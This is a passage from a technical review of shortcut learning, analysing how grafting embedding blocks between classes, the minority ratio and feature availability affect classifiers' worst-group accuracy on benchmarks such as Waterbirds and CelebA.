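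For text, Grunenwald and colleagues used a frozen language model that turns each text into 768 numbers by averaging over its words. A word inserted once into a long review would contribute little to that average, but inserting it before many function words gives it more weight. An encoder that summarised texts differently would need a different number of insertions.

Harutyunyan and colleagues made a version of Waterbirds with a strong cue by planting the cue directly in the embeddings. They added a fixed vector of 768 numbers to the embedding of every bird on one background and subtracted it from the embedding of every bird on the other. They scaled the vector so that its norm equalled the average norm of the embeddings. A linear probe then identified the background 100% of the time. Their in-context learner trained on grafted tasks failed completely on this dataset, which they call Waterbirds-severe.

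This is a severe change to the embeddings. Suppose they all originally have length 1 and v is roughly at right angles to the differences between them, as a random direction in 768 dimensions would be. Two birds on the same background stay as far apart as they were, at most 2. Two birds on different backgrounds move apart along v by 2, so if their original distance was d, it becomes √(d² + 4), which is at least 2. The nearest neighbour of any bird then almost certainly has the same background, and a 1-NN classifier is right only if the closest example on that background has the correct label. The embeddings also become about 41% longer on average, so the encoder would not normally produce them from a photograph.

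### Borrowing from the other class

Pasted scenery, digits, squares, invented words and the vector v are not evidence about the class. A lake pasted behind a bird, for example, gives no information about the bird's anatomy. A perfect classifier could therefore ignore the planted cue without losing accuracy.

A grafted block contains real features of the rival class, which would be legitimate evidence for that class in ordinary data. Grafting is therefore closer to a usually helpful trait, such as a dark wing, appearing in some members of the other species than to a hospital tag appearing on an X-ray.

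Taking the block from the original data also limits how strong the cue can be, because the block separates the classes only as well as those dimensions did there. By contrast, an experimenter can enlarge a square or lengthen v without limit. Swapping can't produce anything like Waterbirds-severe unless the chosen dimensions already separate the classes that sharply.

It is less clear, however, what counts as a mistake when the graft is in an embedding. A puffin pasted onto a forest is still entirely a puffin, but a cat with a quarter of its embedding from a dog counts as a cat because the experimenter kept the label. A classifier trained on ungrafted animals would have good reason to use that quarter of the embedding and would make errors on grafted animals, much as the skin network trained on clean images did on noisy ones. Those errors would not be evidence of a shortcut, so here too the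 useful comparison is with a classifier trained without grafts.

Grafting may also leave a trace that Waterbirds avoids. Here, only the grafted minority examples combine two photographs. Numbers from one photograph tend to be correlated in ways that numbers from different photographs are not. A capable learner might detect this mismatch in a grafted query and choose the class opposite to the one the block indicates, which would always be right. It would then score well without having learned to disregard the block. Experimenters could prevent this by giving each majority example a block from another photograph of its own class, so that every example combined two photographs.

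### What embedding-level planting gains and loses

The main advantage of grafting saved embeddings is that it can produce many more tasks. Waterbirds required an outline for every bird and produced one classification task, and Spawrious required over 150,000 generated images for six versions of its test. Grafting embeddings takes so little work that Harutyunyan and colleagues could make four million tasks.

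Planting in embeddings is also exact. The experimenter knows which numbers came from which photograph. There is no outline to get slightly wrong, no generator that might leave out part of a prompt, and no later encoding step that could weaken the cue. The block and the remaining dimensions are in separate positions, as the hospital example requires, although a visible trait such as fur colour may be spread over both. "Core" and "spurious" therefore refer here to sets of numbers, not to properties that a person could name.

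People can't check a grafted embedding by looking at it, as they can check whether the bird in a Waterbirds image is still recognisable or whether an altered film review still makes sense. There may be no possible photograph that would produce the embedding.

The larger limitation is that the test covers only the classifier on top of the encoder. How much this matters depends on where shortcuts arise. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite several studies that attribute most of the problem to the final classifier, and the dominoes provide some support. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, networks were trained with digits that matched the label 95% or 99% of the time. A new final layer could still decode the bottom half of the image from their representations with almost the best achievable accuracy, so the networks had learned the core feature but the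 original final layer had not used it properly.

But encoders can pick up shortcuts too. When Stojnić and colleagues tied JPEG settings to image classes during training, traces of those settings appeared in the embeddings. Grafting happens after the encoder has produced the embeddings, so if it represents a camel mostly by the sand around it, the sand is already part of the "camel" embedding and a grafted test will count it as a genuine feature of the class.

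## How many examples carry the other class's features

The minority ratio m is the share of each class's examples that carry the other class's features. It determines how well the grafted block predicts the label and, together with the class size, how many counterexamples a learner trains on.

### How well the block alone predicts the label

Suppose a classifier sees only the block and correctly identifies the class it came from with probability a. In a majority example, the block comes from the labelled class, so the classifier gets the label right with probability a. In a minority example, the block comes from the other class, so the classifier gets the label right only by mistaking the block's origin, which has probability 1 − a. Its overall accuracy is therefore

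(1 − m)a + m(1 − a).

With m = 0.10 and a = 0.95, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The formula is equivalent to ½ + (1 − 2m)(a − ½), so grafting multiplies the block's advantage over guessing by 1 − 2m. The gap between the class averages shrinks by the same factor.

If a classifier using only the other dimensions is right with probability r, the block is the better predictor only if m is below (a − r)/(2a − 1). With a = 0.95 and r = 0.90, the threshold is 5.6%, so the block would be the better predictor at a 2% ratio but not at 10%. When the block is only an eighth of the embedding, the other dimensions probably identify the class at least as well as the block does, in which case any ratio above zero makes the block the worse predictor.

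A worse predictor can still be useful. At m = 0.10, a block that clearly comes from class B occurs nine times as often with label B as with label A. When the rest of the embedding is ambiguous, using the block should therefore improve a classifier's accuracy on data like its training data, and relying on it is a mistake only on the balanced queries.

### The two limits

At m = 0.5 the formula gives ½ whatever the value of a, so the block alone does not help predict the class, which is why the queries use this ratio. Using it for the labelled examples too gives a control with no shortcut to learn. Harutyunyan and colleagues did this on Waterbirds with 128 labelled examples, 32 per group, and their in-context learner reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4%. A similar learner, trained on longer sequences with a 10% ratio, reached 89.9% with 128 examples. The difference is smaller than the variation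 between training runs, which suggests that the background in these embeddings did little to mislead the learner.

When m = 0, as in the smallest grafted tasks, the labelled examples don't indicate which features are core, so relying on the block is not a fault in the learner. Such a test can still show which features a method tends to use, as the dominoes did, but it cannot show that the method failed to use evidence about which features are core.

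Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, approached this limit in steps. They put a coloured border around the photographs in CIFAR-10, with one colour for each of the ten classes, and tested the network on photographs without borders:

| How often the border had the colour of its class | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
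| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

The final accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. Removing the last 5% of counterexamples lowered accuracy by 48 points, far more than all the earlier steps combined. Even in the first row, colour is already a strong cue, because it is right half the time and there are ten classes.

Counterexamples show that the block is unreliable, but they identify the core features only if those features have fewer exceptions. If two species look so alike that the other dimensions also mislead in 10% of cases, a learner without group labels has no basis for choosing those dimensions over the block. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that a learner trained on data from one source generally needs labels for the spurious feature to distinguish it from the core features.

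### Why reliance grows as the ratio falls

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) covers the cases between the limits with a simple model that reduces each image in a set of coloured digits to two numbers. The core feature c is +1 for a one and −1 for a zero, and the spurious feature s is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The correlation between c and s is α, so colour and digit match with probability (1 + α)/2, and α = 1 − 2m, where m is the minority ratio.

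Let a linear model predict the label, also +1 or −1, as w₁c + w₂s. Since c always equals the label, the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 make no errors. But training often adds a penalty on large weights, here λ(w₁² + w₂²), to the average squared error. Putting all the weight on one feature costs λ, while splitting it equally between two features costs half as much. The more often the features agree, the less accuracy the model loses by splitting. The best weights are

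w₁ = (1 + λ − α²) / ((1 + λ)² − α²) and w₂ = λα / ((1 + λ)² − α²).

With λ = 0.1, they take these values:

| Minority ratio m | Core weight w₁ | Spurious weight w₂ | Output for a minority example with label +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

The core feature predicts the label perfectly in every row, yet the spurious weight rises steadily as counterexamples become rarer. The outputs for minority examples have the correct sign until m reaches 0, but they move closer to zero, so noise in the core feature would cause more errors at low ratios.

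Bombari and Mondelli prove related results for data with many dimensions. Linear regression without a penalty learns no spurious correlation on average, given enough examples. But under certain conditions, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data also makes the model rely somewhat on the spurious feature. They also study a model that passes its inputs through many random nonlinear units and has far more adjustable weights than training examples. This model behaves like linear regression with a penalty even when the experimenter sets none, which helps explain why large models can pick up spurious correlations without one.

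### Twenty counterexamples are few enough to memorise

A 10% ratio gives 20 counterexamples in a class of 200 and 2,000 in a class of 20,000. The formula for the block's accuracy is the same in both cases, but a model may be able to learn 20 exceptions one by one without finding a rule that covers new ones. Even a linear classifier can normally fit all the labelled examples in a grafted task, whatever their labels, because there are at most 400 of them in 768 dimensions.

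Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied this behaviour in models larger than needed to fit every training example. In their synthetic data, each example had 100 core numbers, centred on the label (+1 or −1) with a standard deviation of 10, and 100 spurious numbers, centred on the spurious feature with a standard deviation of 1. The training set had 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority groups. They gave the minority examples extra weight in training so each group counted equally.

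A relatively small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%. For very large models it was about 55%, although they made no errors on the training set. A calculation from the settings shows that averaging the 100 core numbers gives the wrong label for about 16% of examples, or 480 of the 3,000. The spurious numbers reveal the spurious feature almost perfectly, so a rule based on them is wrong only for the 300 minority examples. A model that can memorise its exceptions therefore has fewer to memorise if it uses the spurious feature. A small model can't memorise them, and errors on minority examples add more to its training loss because those examples have extra weight, so it has to use the core numbers.

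Two further simulations fit this account. When all groups were equally common, the large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious numbers with noise, increasing model size again did no harm. They also found that discarding majority examples helped large models much more than giving minority examples extra weight did. Discarding raises the proportion of counterexamples without changing their number, and it also makes the shortcut less useful.

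Later experiments do not support a general rule that larger models are worse. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger pretrained networks did not reduce worst-group accuracy, and improved it on Waterbirds. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks of 3.4 to 101 million weights and found that larger size generally helped, but only when they balanced the classes suitably. Otherwise it made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. The 2020 result is best read as describing what can happen under particular training conditions.

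The claim that networks memorise minority examples has better support. In *FairDropout* (2025), researchers switched off neurons until a network changed its prediction for a training example, which took fewer neurons for minority examples than for majority ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) also describes a small set of neurons that strongly affects training accuracy on minority examples but barely affects it on majority ones. These differences would be unlikely if the network classified both kinds of example by the same core features.

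To balance the classes in the Waterbirds dataset, LaBonte and colleagues randomly removed landbirds until there were as many as waterbirds. The share of landbirds on water stayed at about 5%, but their expected number fell from 184 to 56, and worst-group accuracy dropped. They attribute the drop to the loss of these counterexamples, though the procedure also removed about 2,400 landbirds on land. Showing the smaller class more often avoids discarding data but repeats the same few counterexamples. On CelebA and a set of online comments, this made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training.

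Grafting could more cleanly separate the effect of the number of counterexamples from the effect of their ratio to the class size. An experimenter could keep 20 counterexamples per class while increasing the class from 200 to 400 to 1,000 examples, which lowers the ratio from 10% to 5% to 2%. Harutyunyan and colleagues used one target ratio throughout and say future work should vary the strength of the correlation.

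### Doubling the ratio on Waterbirds

The nearest thing to a comparison of ratios in their paper is between two ways of using Waterbirds. The full training set has a ratio of about 5%. For their main experiments, they drew sets of 512 examples with equal classes and a 10% ratio. The methods reached these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Full set, 4,795 examples | Resampled, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
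| 1-NN | 90.03% | 93.40% |
| ERM | 84.23% | 88.48% |
| GroupDRO | 92.43% | 91.12% |

ERM gained more than four points with about a ninth of the data and fewer counterexamples, roughly 25 per minority group instead of 56 and 184. The higher ratio cannot be credited with the whole gain, because the class balance changed too. In the full set, landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1. Balancing the classes alone would reduce this to 19 to 1, and raising the ratio to 10% reduces it further to 9 to 1. Class balancing therefore reduced this imbalance more than the higher ratio did, but these figures do not show how much each contributed to accuracy.

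By contrast, GroupDRO lost 1.3 points. It already focuses training on the group with the highest error, so it probably had less to gain from resampling, and it still had fewer examples to train on.

Difficulty also depends on more than the ratio. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% for ERM on Waterbirds, 27 points below the figure for ERM on DINOv2 embeddings of the full set. Both results use the same birds and the standard 5% ratio, so the gap must come from the network and its training.

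### Symmetric and asymmetric designs

Grafted tasks have the same minority ratio in both classes. For CelebA, where the correlation is uneven, Harutyunyan and colleagues used 25% non-blond men, 25% non-blond women, 5% blond men and 45% blond women, so the minority ratio is 50% among non-blond people and 10% among blond people.

For a block that always reveals its origin, the accuracy formula still works with the average of the two ratios if the classes are the same size. A rule based only on sex would be right for 70% of the CelebA examples, and one based only on background would be right for 90% of the resampled Waterbirds examples. In these CelebA data, being male is also stronger evidence of hair color than being female, since a man is five times as likely to be non-blond as blond, while a woman is less than twice as likely to be blond as non-blond.

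A weaker average correlation did not make CelebA easier than Waterbirds. With 512 labelled examples, worst-group accuracy was 49.9% for ERM, 61.5% for GroupDRO and only 37.8% for 1-NN, which had been the best of the three on Waterbirds. Yet the smallest group had about 25 examples in both cases. The test on MultiNLI, whose sentence pairs often contain negation words when they are contradictions, used a symmetric 10% design, and all three methods scored between 86% and 88%. These datasets differ in much more than symmetry, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

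Delzer and Bender made a closer comparison in their 2026 reproducibility study by building both designs from the same data. Each version had 800 training images. In the symmetric design, 2% of each class were minority examples. In the asymmetric design, one class was evenly split and the other had a 2% minority. Either way, a minority group had just eight training images. (Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, also used a 2% ratio, with a balanced test set.)

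The four sources were Squares (artificial images in which the brightness of a small square is core and that of the background is spurious), portraits of smiling people with a planted watermark, portraits of blond people with sex as the spurious feature, and tissue images whose colours differ between two hospitals. Networks trained from scratch with ERM gave these test results, where "average" is the mean accuracy of the four groups:

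| Data | Average, symmetric | Average, asymmetric | Worst group, symmetric | Worst group, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 68.1% | 1.8% | 12.0% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 59.4% | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Blond | 72.7% | 76.2% | 38.2% | 40.6% |
| Tissue | 55.3% | 75.4% | 9.2% | 42.1% |

Seven of the eight networks clearly memorised the minority training images, since they classified every one correctly. These seven include the network that got 1.8% in its worst group on the symmetric Squares test.

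The asymmetric versions have higher average accuracy throughout, partly because they have one minority group instead of two. A network that fails completely on minority groups and is perfect elsewhere averages 50% in the symmetric design and 75% in the asymmetric one. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem, and on that measure the asymmetric version was easier in three cases and harder for the smiling portraits.

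Delzer and Bender then tried five methods of correcting the networks, including GroupDRO, and found no clear pattern in which methods suited which design. They could have missed a modest pattern, because a validation set of 200 images contained only two from each minority group. When they chose between settings, accuracy on such a group could be only 0%, 50% or 100%. At a 2% grafting ratio, an experimenter would need 1,000 validation examples per class to have 20 counterexamples in each.

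## Which features are swapped, and how many

The minority ratio determines how often the grafted block misleads the classifier, and the choice of dimensions determines how strongly. Harutyunyan and colleagues always used random blocks, which made up 13% of the embedding on average and 26% at most. They suggested that future work vary the margin a spurious feature provides. That margin depends on the block, as a simple classifier shows.

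### What a block of a given size does to the margin

The following illustrative calculation does not come from any of the papers. It uses a nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the labelled embeddings of each class and gives a new example the label of the closer average. The calculation assumes that the classes are equally large and that examples scatter around their class average with independent noise of the same size in every dimension.

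Let Δ be the list of differences between the two class averages before grafting. The signal share q is the fraction of Δ's squared length that lies in the block, which is the sum of Δ(j)² over the block's dimensions divided by the sum over all dimensions. An example's margin is the classifier's score in favour of the correct label, so a negative margin is an error. Margins are scaled so that their average is exactly 1 in a task without grafts.

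The classifier weights each dimension by the gap between the two averages it has computed. Outside the block, grafting doesn't change the gap, and these dimensions contribute 1 − q to the average margin of every example. Inside the block, the gap shrinks to 1 − 2m times its original size, so the block's contribution has size (1 − 2m)q. It counts towards the correct label in a majority example and against it in a minority example. The average margins are therefore

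majority: (1 − q) + (1 − 2m)q = 1 − 2mq

minority: (1 − q) − (1 − 2m)q = 1 − 2(1 − m)q.

With m = 0.1 and q = 0.13, the majority margin is 0.974 and the minority margin is 0.766. The minority margin reaches zero only when q is about 0.56. Even a classifier that ignored the block would show part of the loss, because it would have less evidence to use.

Accuracy depends on more than the average margin. Noise spreads individual margins around the average, and the longer the list of weights (in the geometric sense), the more noise enters the score. Grafting shortens the weights to √(1 − 4m(1 − m)q) times their original length. The table assumes noise that puts the average ungrafted margin two standard deviations above zero, with m = 0.1:

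| Signal share q | Majority margin | Minority margin | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.13 | 0.974 | 0.766 | 97.7% | 94.2% |
| 0.26 | 0.948 | 0.532 | 97.7% | 86.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 97.7% | 58.7% |
| 0.56 | 0.889 | 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% |

Majority accuracy hardly changes, because the smaller weights on the block also reduce the noise it adds. An experimenter who checked only majority examples would not notice the graft, even if the classifier did no better than chance on minority examples.

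The effect is also harder to see in easy tasks. If the ungrafted margin were three standard deviations above zero, an average block would lower minority accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.1%. A classifier that makes full use of the block could therefore still have high minority accuracy if the two species look very different.

### Random dimensions carry an average share

The formulas depend on q, but Harutyunyan's group controlled k, the number of dimensions swapped. When the dimensions are chosen at random, q equals k/768 on average. How far a particular block departs from this average depends on how evenly the class difference is spread across the embedding.

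If the differences in the 768 dimensions follow a bell curve centred on zero, the signal share of a random block of 100 dimensions averages 13%, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If the whole difference were instead split equally among ten dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 11 points, and roughly a quarter of the blocks would contain none of the ten. Two tasks with the same k could then differ greatly in difficulty.

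Studies of pretrained networks suggest that class information is more evenly spread across features than concentrated in a few. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on random subsets of an embedding's dimensions. With 20% of a ResNet-50's dimensions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of that with all 2,048. Results varied little between random subsets, as expected if no small set of dimensions were indispensable.

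The number of dimensions a classifier needs depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues could discard 90% of the ResNet-50 dimensions and still keep 90% of the full embedding's performance on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes. On a set of flower photographs with 102 classes, they could discard only 20% while keeping the same share of performance. Grafted tasks have two classes, so the dimensions outside even the largest block are probably enough for most of them.

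Other kinds of embedding behave similarly. For text, *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly removing up to half the dimensions reduces classification accuracy only slightly. *How Much of a Model Do We Need?* (2026) compared the first, last and randomly chosen dimensions of three networks for satellite images, using a nearest-neighbour classifier related to the 1-NN in the grafting experiments. Which dimensions were used made almost no difference except at very small embedding sizes.

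This redundancy conflicts with the assumption of independent noise. If many dimensions share the same information and errors, a block with 13% of the signal can classify nearly as well as the remaining dimensions. This would change the accuracies but not the average margins above, which depend only on the class averages.

### Chosen dimensions can carry much more

An experimenter can change q without changing k by choosing which dimensions to swap. In the bell-curve example, the 100 dimensions with the largest class differences hold 51% of the signal, and the 100 with the smallest hold about 0.1%. At m = 0.1, the average minority margin would be 0.07 after swapping the 100 largest, almost 1 after swapping the 100 smallest, and 0.77 after swapping 100 at random.

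A few selected dimensions can carry most of the useful information in an embedding. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) cites an earlier study of a 64-dimensional embedding of satellite data, in which 2 to 12 selected dimensions, depending on the type of land, gave 98% of the baseline performance. In its own test, however, no selection improved on all 64. It attributes this to a signal that is highly redundant but thinly spread across the dimensions, so dropping some always lowers performance, but only slightly.

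*Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that the signal is even more concentrated in BERT, an early language model. Two selected dimensions matched the full set on all but two of the paper's language tasks, and three matched it on all but one. The model had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further for its task, which may have concentrated the signal. The result is therefore weaker evidence about an embedding from a frozen network, such as the one in the grafting experiments.

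High accuracy from a few dimensions doesn't show what share of the signal they carry, because the other dimensions may carry the same information. The experimenter has to calculate q from the class averages, preferably on photographs that aren't part of the task.

### Whether a dimension corresponds to a trait

Swapping individual dimensions would cleanly transfer a visible trait, such as a dog's ears or fur, only if that trait had its own dimensions.

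In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used Waterbirds to look for dimensions of this kind in three networks. They estimated how strongly each pixel influenced each dimension, subtracted the average influence of background pixels from that of bird pixels, and ranked the dimensions by the difference. They then trained linear classifiers on the highest-ranked ones.

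They repeated the procedure after a random rotation of the embeddings. A rotation preserves all distances and all the information available to a linear classifier, but every new dimension is a mixture of the old ones. If single dimensions of the original embedding were specialised for birds or backgrounds, selection should work better before the rotation than after it. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

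| Network | All dimensions | Selected original dimensions | Selected rotated dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 67.7% (100 kept) | 55.8% (300 kept) |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 88.0% (350 kept) | 85.6% (350 kept) |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 79.8% (100 kept) | 76.6% (100 kept) |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 88.6% (700 kept) | 89.2% (700 kept) |

For ResNet-50 and RegNetY, selecting original dimensions raised worst-group accuracy, and the rotation removed some or all of the gain. These embeddings are partly axis-aligned, meaning some dimensions respond mainly to the bird or mainly to the background. Darbinyan and colleagues could not detect this alignment in DINOv2, the network used for the grafted tasks. Keeping 100 dimensions lowered its accuracy, and keeping 700 made no clear difference, with or without the rotation.

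The background was still separable in DINOv2, but only in directions that combine many dimensions. A linear transformation trained to put bird and background information into separate parts raised worst-group accuracy to 93.5% when the classifier used only the bird part. Training the transformation required background labels. A classifier that used the first 20 principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, reached only 80.6%. Darbinyan and colleagues report that the principal components usually contain spurious features.

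Language models show a similar partial alignment. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) measured how well the individual dimensions of one model match those of another. The average score was 0.27 for the original dimensions and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The original dimensions scored higher in all 12 pairs of models, so they are special, but only slightly.

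A random block of DINOv2 dimensions is therefore best understood as carrying a little of everything the network represents about the donor, such as its shape, colouring and surroundings. To graft one trait, an experimenter could find the directions that represent it, rotate the embeddings so that each of these directions lines up with a single dimension, swap those dimensions and rotate back. The core and spurious features would still occupy separate positions in the rotated embedding.

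### Predictivity and availability in a controlled experiment

The signal share measures how much evidence the block contains. Whether a model relies on that evidence also depends on its availability. Hermann and colleagues varied availability separately from predictivity in the artificial data from the first section.

Their generator starts with a label y, either +1 or −1, and draws z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each has a mean of yμ, with its own μ, and a standard deviation of 1. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label. A μ of 1.28 gives ρ = 90%, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%. Within each class, z_s and z_c have a correlation of 0.6.

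The generator then hides the two numbers in an input of 100 dimensions. It multiplies each number by a scale α and by its own random direction w of length 1, and adds the results:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c.

The scale α is called amplification. A larger α makes the feature occupy more of the input without making it more predictive. Availability also depends on nesting, which passes the feature through random nonlinear layers that a model has to undo to recover it.

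Because the features are correlated, even the best classifier for the training data uses both. Its weights are proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c for the shortcut and μ_c − 0.6μ_s for the core feature. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, these are 0.27 and 0.66, so the shortcut should receive about two fifths of the core feature's weight. Amplifying a feature by α doesn't change how much the best classifier relies on it, because dividing the feature's weight by α cancels the amplification.

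Hermann and colleagues therefore measured reliance relative to the best classifier. They presented each model with 900 combinations of z_s and z_c on an even grid and recorded its decisions ŷ. Reliance is

(2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ),

where n = 900. With decisions counted as 0 or 1, the value is +1 for a model that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that finds the best classifier for data of this kind. A model with zero bias may still use the shortcut, and would then lose accuracy on balanced test data. Worst-group accuracy counts those errors, but shortcut bias excludes reliance that the training data justify.

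The networks in which availability outweighed predictivity had eight layers and were trained on 3,200 examples, and one of them had a bias of 0.53. At a scale ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 85%, deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks also relied more on a shallowly nested shortcut than on a deeply nested core feature of the same scale.

Hermann and colleagues derived how the function learned by very wide two-layer networks responds to small changes in each feature's scale. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their scales. A network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and μ. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85% and the core feature's is 90%, a shortcut with a 24% larger scale would be enough to make the network more sensitive to it. The proof assumes little noise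 and approximates the ReLU, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative, so the result gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

Hermann and colleagues also tested these ideas on images of a circle and a square, using the circle's colour as the shortcut and the square's colour as the core feature. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour, even if it was the worse predictor, so size acted much like amplification.

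The Waterbirds experiment kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images whose background matched the bird and fell on the others. Both changes were much larger than for the best classifier, so predictivity alone cannot explain them.

Accuracy on images with mismatched backgrounds improved when Hermann and colleagues made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of scenery or turning the scenery grey. Such changes also affected a frozen ResNet-50 with a newly trained final layer, although pretraining reduced the background's influence. The frozen model is the case most like grafting, because only the classifier on top of the embedding learned from the biased data.

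Grafted blocks are an easy case in this framework. The class gap in an average random block is √(0.13/0.87), or 0.39, times as long as in the other dimensions, and in the largest block it is 0.59 times as long. Hermann and colleagues always made the shortcut's scale at least as large as the core feature's. The comparison is inexact because their scaling enlarges noise as well as signal, but it suggests that a low reliance score on random grafts is weak evidence about shortcuts that are more available than the core feature. Grafting also leaves nesting unchanged, since the block and the other dimensions come from the same layer of the same network.

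### When scale matters to a linear classifier

The scale of a feature can matter even for linear models, despite the finding that they have little bias. This is relevant to classifiers on top of embeddings, which are often linear. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using artificial inputs of 300 numbers. One number equalled the label, one was a shortcut multiplied by 10, and the other 298 were noise. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples.

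A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on the test set. It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples whose shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others, even though its inputs included the correct answer.

This happens because training continues after the model has separated the classes. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, then pushes the model towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut is ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the correct answer. The model therefore uses the shortcut for most examples and fits the exceptions with the noise, which doesn't help on new data.

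Several differences could explain why Hermann and colleagues found so little bias in linear models. They trained with squared error, their core feature predicted the label imperfectly, and they had 32 training examples per dimension, which made exceptions hard to memorise. A grafted task has 400 labelled examples in 768 dimensions, a ratio closer to that in Puli's experiment.

However, an ordinary graft doesn't magnify the shortcut. Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut dominates when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples, there are enough dimensions for each exception, and the magnification exceeds a constant times √(d/k), where d is the number of dimensions and k here is the number of exceptions. A full grafted task has 768 dimensions and 40 exceptions, so √(d/k) is about 4.4, but its exceptions are exactly a tenth of the examples, which just misses the first condition.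 The theorem therefore doesn't predict failure on ordinary grafts, but it gives a reason to expect trouble if an experimenter enlarged the block's values.

With squared error, a feature's scale matters only when training penalises large weights. The previous section's model of coloured digits, based on Bombari and Mondelli, shows the effect of making the colour feature ten times as large. At a 10% minority ratio and a penalty of λ = 0.1, the output for a minority example with label +1 falls only from 0.67 to 0.61. At λ = 1, it falls from 0.17 to −0.31, so the example is misclassified. Bombari and Mondelli's general result links a spurious feature's simplicity to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, which measures how far the feature's values spread along their main direction.

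### Measuring availability on real data

Hermann and colleagues could set availability because they generated the features. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose a way to measure it in existing data. Let g list the value of a feature (+1 or −1) for every example, and let K be a table showing how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. Availability is

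gᵀKg / (|g|² ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the overall size of the table. The score is high when training on an example pushes the outputs for other examples with the same feature value in the same direction.

In Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut was more available to a pretrained ResNet-18 than the correct label was. In digit images with a patch in the corner, the patch became more available as it grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. Lim and colleagues identified the shortcuts in the two photograph collections by inspecting the network's test predictions, so the close match between those shortcuts and the predictions is not independent evidence.

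The same measure can be worked out for grafting with a linear model, for which K contains the products of pairs of embeddings. If the embeddings are centred on zero, and noise is left out, the availability of the block's class relative to that of the correct label is

[(1 − 2m)²(1 − q) + q] / [(1 − q) + (1 − 2m)²q].

At m = 0.1, this gives 0.72 for an average block and 0.81 for the largest. Noise increases both availabilities by the same amount, which brings their ratio closer to 1, but the block becomes the more available feature only when q exceeds 0.5. By this measure, random grafts reverse the order that Lim and colleagues found in Waterbirds and CelebA.

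In Lim and colleagues' linear model, a feature with a larger scale is learned faster but can end up with a smaller weight. The smaller weight doesn't necessarily mean less influence, because it multiplies larger values. By their formula for separate clusters, the feature's contribution to the output for a typical example still grows with scale if the noise stays the same.

They also dispute that the preference for large margins is the main cause of shortcut learning. Penalising large outputs reduces that preference, but as the penalty grows, the solution approaches the one found by training with squared error, which still favours the feature shared by most examples. Reducing the preference for large margins may therefore not stop a classifier from using a grafted block.

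Availability can also differ between types of network. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) encoded each feature in a string of bits. The feature's value depended on whether an unknown half of the bits contained an odd number of ones, so longer strings made it less available. Random errors made it less predictive. Transformers handled errors better than simple layered networks did, but did worse on long strings.

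In one experiment, Paren combined five short features that were 60% predictive with one perfect feature. With 8,000 examples, both types of network usually struggled to learn the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits. These transformers learned by changing their weights, so the result does not transfer directly to an in-context learner. But it suggests that the ranking of methods on grafted tasks, where the core and spurious features are equally easy to extract, could change if the core feature were harder to extract.

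### Size, choice and scale compared

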